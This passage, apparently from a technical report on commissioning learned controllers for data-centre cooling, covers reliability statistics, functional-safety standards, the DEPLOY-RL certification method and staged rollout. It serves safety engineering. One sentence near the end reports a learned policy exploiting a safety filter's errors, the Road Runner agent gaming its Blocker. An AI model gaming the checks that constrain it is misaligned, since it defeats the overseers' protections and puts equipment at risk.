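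A sensible design therefore keeps the plant within limits during foreseeable faults even if nobody intervenes, and treats successful overrides as extra protection. Owners can make successful overrides more likely through practice. Operators might run the plant themselves for an hour every week, at varying times and loads, which would maintain their skills and show how long a takeover takes. If the hour is fixed in advance, the controller should prepare for it, for instance by leaving the cold-water store full. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution from the one they propose, because a learner that behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it has no incentive to prepare.

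## How much reliability can be shown before and during commissioning

A plant owner about to switch on a learned controller wants to know how often it will fail. The most direct evidence is a record of operation without failures, but ruling out rare failures takes a very long record. Proofs for shields, filters and switching rules can give stronger assurance if their assumptions hold, but much of the evidence for those assumptions also comes from tests.

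### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A large p makes a clean record unlikely, and the usual convention is to rule out any p for which its chance is below 5%. The limit is then

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

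After n trials without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that p, the probability of failure per trial, is below about 3/n. This rule of three also works for continuous operation, with hours in place of trials.

The offline RL policy in the Chinese data centre ran for 2,000 hours without breaking a limit, which gives an upper bound of 3/2,000 = 0.0015 violations per hour, or about 13 a year. A policy with that violation rate would still have about a 5% chance of running for 2,000 hours without breaking a limit.

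If the target is at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, showing that a controller meets it takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, or about 34 years at one plant. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. A hundred identical plants could collect 300,000 hours in about four months, but if those months fell in winter, the record would not show how the controller performs in hot weather.

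In general, ruling out a failure that happens once a month on average takes three months without one, and ruling out a failure that happens once a summer takes three summers without one. If the controller fails only in heatwaves, the evidence depends on the number of heatwaves in the record rather than the number of hours, because hours within the same heatwave are not independent. After three heatwaves without a failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure in each heatwave.

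The rule also assumes that the controller doesn't change and that someone would have noticed a failure. A policy retrained every night has at most a day's record of its own, which rules out only failure rates above 3/24 = 0.125 per hour. Engineers must also fix the length of the test in advance. If they restart the test after each failure, even a poor controller will eventually pass.

### Limit breaches and dangerous failures

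A server aisle at 25.5 °C has breached a 25 °C limit, but probably without harming anyone or anything. In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, a dangerous failure is one that stops a protective system from acting when needed. A count of temperature breaches does not measure such failures.

A controller's operating record can be combined with tests of a separate safety device. Suppose every breach would damage the servers unless a separate thermostat started emergency cooling. A 2,000-hour record without a breach gives an upper bound of 0.0015 breaches per hour. To keep damage below one event in 100,000 hours, the thermostat may fail in at most one breach out of 150. By the rule of three, showing this would take 450 tests without a failure, or 75 hours at ten minutes each. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least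 90% confidence.

Adding a simple, separate device therefore cuts the testing needed from 34 years to about three months of operation and two weeks of thermostat tests. The calculation assumes that the thermostat works as well in a real breach as in a test, and that nothing causes the controller and thermostat to fail together. Two weeks of tests also can't reveal wear, so someone has to repeat them over the years.

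### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as starting emergency cooling. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously or acts often, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. By the rule of three, demonstrating the highest level would take about 34,000 years of operation without a dangerous failure.

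Engineers therefore rely on other evidence. They calculate the rate of random hardware failures from component data and limit design faults through strict rules for specifying, writing and checking the software. This is much easier for a thermostat with one threshold than for a neural network, which is the main reason to keep the safety function outside the learned controller.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces an ISO and IEC technical report that explains why the usual safety methods fit machine learning poorly. Training data replace the written specification, so engineers can't trace each behaviour back to a requirement. Adding training examples to reduce one risk can weaken protection against another. If the system keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

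The technical report gives an example of how to classify uses of AI by how they can affect safety. At level A, AI is part of the safety-related system. At level B, engineers use AI only to develop that system. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, separation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on it. Only level D allows learning during operation.

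A learned chiller controller may belong in level C rather than level D, where most owners would probably put it, because the example given for level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the existing controller triggers emergency cooling once a year, while the learned controller saves energy by running warmer and triggers it ten times a year. If emergency cooling fails once in 150 demands, the expected interval between damaging events falls from 150 years to 15, even though the protective system is unchanged. An owner should therefore count these demands from the first day and keep the controller's operating limits well short of the point at which protection acts.

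The rules for AI inside safety functions are unfinished. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the next is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* includes AI that existing methods cover only partly, but only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. Comments on a draft of that specification's examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

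DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes planned requirements that also cover conventional safety functions protecting a system that uses AI. Owners can already build such a protective system under the existing standard. The BSI draft mainly concerns harm to people and the environment, but owners may also apply it to protect equipment, such as servers that could overheat.

### Certifying a policy by testing

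Testing can support more modest claims about the learned policy itself. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) present a procedure in *DEPLOY-RL* for deciding whether a trained policy is ready for use. The owner first writes a contract that lists the conditions the policy must handle, the largest acceptable share of failures (5% in their tests), the procedure's allowed error rate (10%) and a fallback controller. They tested the procedure on a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant.

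Each simulated run receives a score

$$f=1-(0.5\,v+0.3\,c+0.2\,r)$$

where v is the rate of limit violations, c measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and r is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. This is lenient, because a run with v = 0.2, c = 0.2 and r = 0.1 scores 0.82 and passes, despite a violation rate of 20%.

On the paper machine, the conditions vary in sensor noise, delay and drift. Random tests would spend many runs on conditions where the policy clearly passes or clearly fails, so the software looks for the boundary between them. It fits a Gaussian process, the type of model SafeOpt uses, to the runs so far. This gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every condition x. The next test goes to the condition with the highest value of

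$$a(x)=-\lvert\mu(x)-0.8\rvert+2\,\sigma(x)+\gamma\,w(x)$$

after some rescaling. The first term favours conditions near the pass mark, the second favours uncertain ones, and w(x) is larger for conditions that the contract treats as common. The weight γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search.

Suppose two conditions each have an uncertainty of 0.1. The first has a predicted score of 0.82 and w = 1, and the second, which is twice as common, has a predicted score of 0.95 and w = 2. With γ = 0.5, their values are 0.68 and 1.05, so the software tests the second condition, although the policy is much more likely to fail in the first. Since w can be as high as 5, the last term can approach 10, while the other two stay roughly between −1 and 2. Favouring common conditions makes sense for estimating how often the policy will fail, but the search may miss a rare condition in which failure would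 do serious damage.

A neural network then turns a summary of the search into an estimated risk p̂ that the policy is unsafe, meaning that it fails in more than 5% of the contract's conditions. To allow for errors in p̂, Jang and colleagues use conformal calibration, which sets a safety margin from the size of past errors. They take 500 other policies, establish by fresh simulation whether each is unsafe (y = 1) or safe (y = 0), and calculate the error

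$$s=\max(0,\ y-\hat p)$$

Only underestimates of danger count. The margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, so at most 49 are larger. The procedure deploys the policy if p̂ + q is at most 0.05, rejects it if p̂ alone exceeds 0.05, and otherwise abstains and leaves the plant to the fallback controller. With q = 0.02, it deploys the policy if p̂ is 0.01, abstains if p̂ is 0.04 and rejects the policy if p̂ is 0.2.

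If the new policy comes from the same source as the 500, its error exceeds q at most 10% of the time. An unsafe policy can pass only if its error exceeds q, so the probability that a policy is both deployed and unsafe is at most 10%. That 10% is a share of all candidates, not of deployed policies. If the procedure deploys 20 of 100 candidates and 10 of those 20 are unsafe, the guarantee holds even though half the deployed policies are unsafe. If fewer than 50 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, q is zero and the calibration does not make the test any stricter.

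The guarantee also fails if engineers select the policy differently from how they selected the calibration policies, for instance by training ten and submitting the one that looks best, as most owners would want.

| Averages over both simulated plants | Deployed policies that failed | Policies with a definite decision |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Decision based on an ensemble of networks | 8.6% | 79.8% |
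| Robust MPC | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| PID | 22.3% | 94.1% |

Jang and colleagues roughly halved the failure rate of the best competing method, though about one deployed policy in 23 was still unsafe. The fallback controller was a more cautious version of robust MPC. Ordinary robust MPC did worse than the certified policies, so abstaining and using the fallback isn't automatically safer. A certified policy may still fail in up to 5% of conditions. On the paper machine, where a run lasts eight hours, that could mean one failed run in 20, or about one a week.

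All these figures depend on the contract matching the plant. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the failure rate rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Repeated recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but that requires data from the new conditions, which an owner won't have on the first day. The experiments were all in simulation, and Jang and colleagues also recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode.

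A simpler test of much the same claim, based on the rule of three, is to draw conditions at random from the contract and simulate the policy in each. A policy that fails in more than 5% of conditions has less than a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure, or 124 runs with at most two. A policy that fails in 1% of conditions passes the 124-run test 87% of the time. The boundary search alone took 152 runs on average, and the calibration required hundreds of additional trained policies. The search seems more valuable for showing engineers where a policy fails, so that they can forbid those conditions or test them further.

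### Several layers together

Owners rarely depend on one safeguard, and combined layers can look extremely reliable on paper. Suppose a filter, a switching monitor and an emergency thermostat each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million. But suppose 10% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three. Then

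$$P(\text{all fail})=0.1\times0.01+(0.9\times0.01)^3\approx0.001$$

With ten demands a year, that is a failure every 100 years instead of every 100,000. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of the failure probability. Removing the third layer would raise that probability only from 0.00100 to 0.00108, whereas cutting the shared portion from 10% to 1% would reduce it to about 0.0001. Separating the layers therefore improves reliability far more here than adding another one.

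The most obvious shared cause of failure is a temperature sensor that feeds all three layers, because they all fail if its reading sticks at a safe value. A wrong limit copied into every layer has the same effect, as does a shared model that underestimates how fast the room warms. The layers may also share a server, a network or a power supply, and they may all need the same valve to open.

Testing each layer separately cannot reveal these causes. Three hundred successful demands on each layer would support the figure of one in 100, but showing that all three fail together less than once in 1,000 demands would take 3,000 joint tests. A quicker method is to create the suspected fault, for example by freezing a sensor reading, cutting the network connection or entering a wrong limit in a simulation, and see which layers still respond. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends simulation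 for this partly because engineers can combine faults that would be unsafe to combine on real equipment.

The same text suggests using different sensors, training data, hardware and development teams for each redundant AI component. Different sensors would help most with the stuck reading.

A filter may also fail more often in operation than in tests if the policy learns to exploit the filter's errors, as the Road Runner agent did with its Blocker. Engineers should therefore measure the failure rate with the policy that will run, and measure it again after retraining.

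### Commissioning in stages

Most published controllers never undergo these tests on real equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* counts 28 control studies. Judging from their abstracts, 18 used only simulation and five used physical hardware or a production site. Commissioning in stages lets an owner collect the missing evidence while limiting the harm a bad decision can do.

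The controller can start in shadow mode, proposing actions while the existing controller runs the plant. Four weeks give 8,064 proposals, enough to find wrong units, missing readings, software crashes and conflicting limits. They also show how often the safety layer would have intervened. If the software runs for all 672 hours without crashing, the rule of three puts the crash rate below about one every nine days, with 95% confidence.

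Shadow mode cannot show how the plant responds to the policy. Suppose the policy proposes chilled water at 8.5 °C while the existing controller keeps it at 7 °C. The rooms stay cool, so the policy proposes 8.5 °C again five minutes later. If the policy had been in control, the rooms would have warmed and it would have had to react. Running shadow mode for longer does not add those reactions to the log.

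In the next stage, operators receive the controller's proposals as advice and carry out the ones they accept. This shows how the plant responds to new setpoints and gives operators time to learn how the controller behaves. Their reasons for rejecting proposals may also reveal limits that nobody has written down. But a clean record at this stage depends on the operators' judgment as well as the controller's proposals. If operators accept 95% of proposals and the other 5% include all the dangerous ones, the record is no evidence that the controller can run alone. This stage has to be short because reviewing every proposal is too much work to sustain.

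The controller can then act on its own within narrow limits, for example with chilled water between 6.5 and 7.5 °C. This is the first real test of the complete loop. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, physical tests can reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in feedback loops and one failure setting off others. The controller may oscillate because a valve moves slowly, or two layers may keep reversing each other's corrections.

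Engineers can use this stage to test the safeguards while staff are present and the plant has spare capacity. They might disconnect the policy's server and check that the fallback controller takes over. Three hundred successful handovers would put the failure rate below about 1%. At ten a day, this takes a month. Repeated stops may wear out the chillers, so some tests should switch control without stopping equipment. The handovers also need to start from different loads and temperatures, because tests on mild mornings are weak evidence of how the fallback will perform on a hot afternoon.

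The owner can then widen the limits, as Google planned to do, but this takes the controller into states it has not visited. A clean month of operation between 6.5 and 7.5 °C is weak evidence about how the controller will behave at 8.5 °C, so the count of clean hours has to start again for the new range. It should also restart after retraining or a major equipment change.

Before each stage, the owner should decide how long it will last, what will count as a failure and which failures will send the controller back a stage. For a target of at most one breach a month, three months without a breach are enough. If the plant starts in April, those months end before the hottest weather, so the controller should keep to the narrow limits on its first hot days, even if the wider ones already apply in milder weather. The emergency thermostat has to work from the first day the controller acts alone,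 so it needs testing before then.
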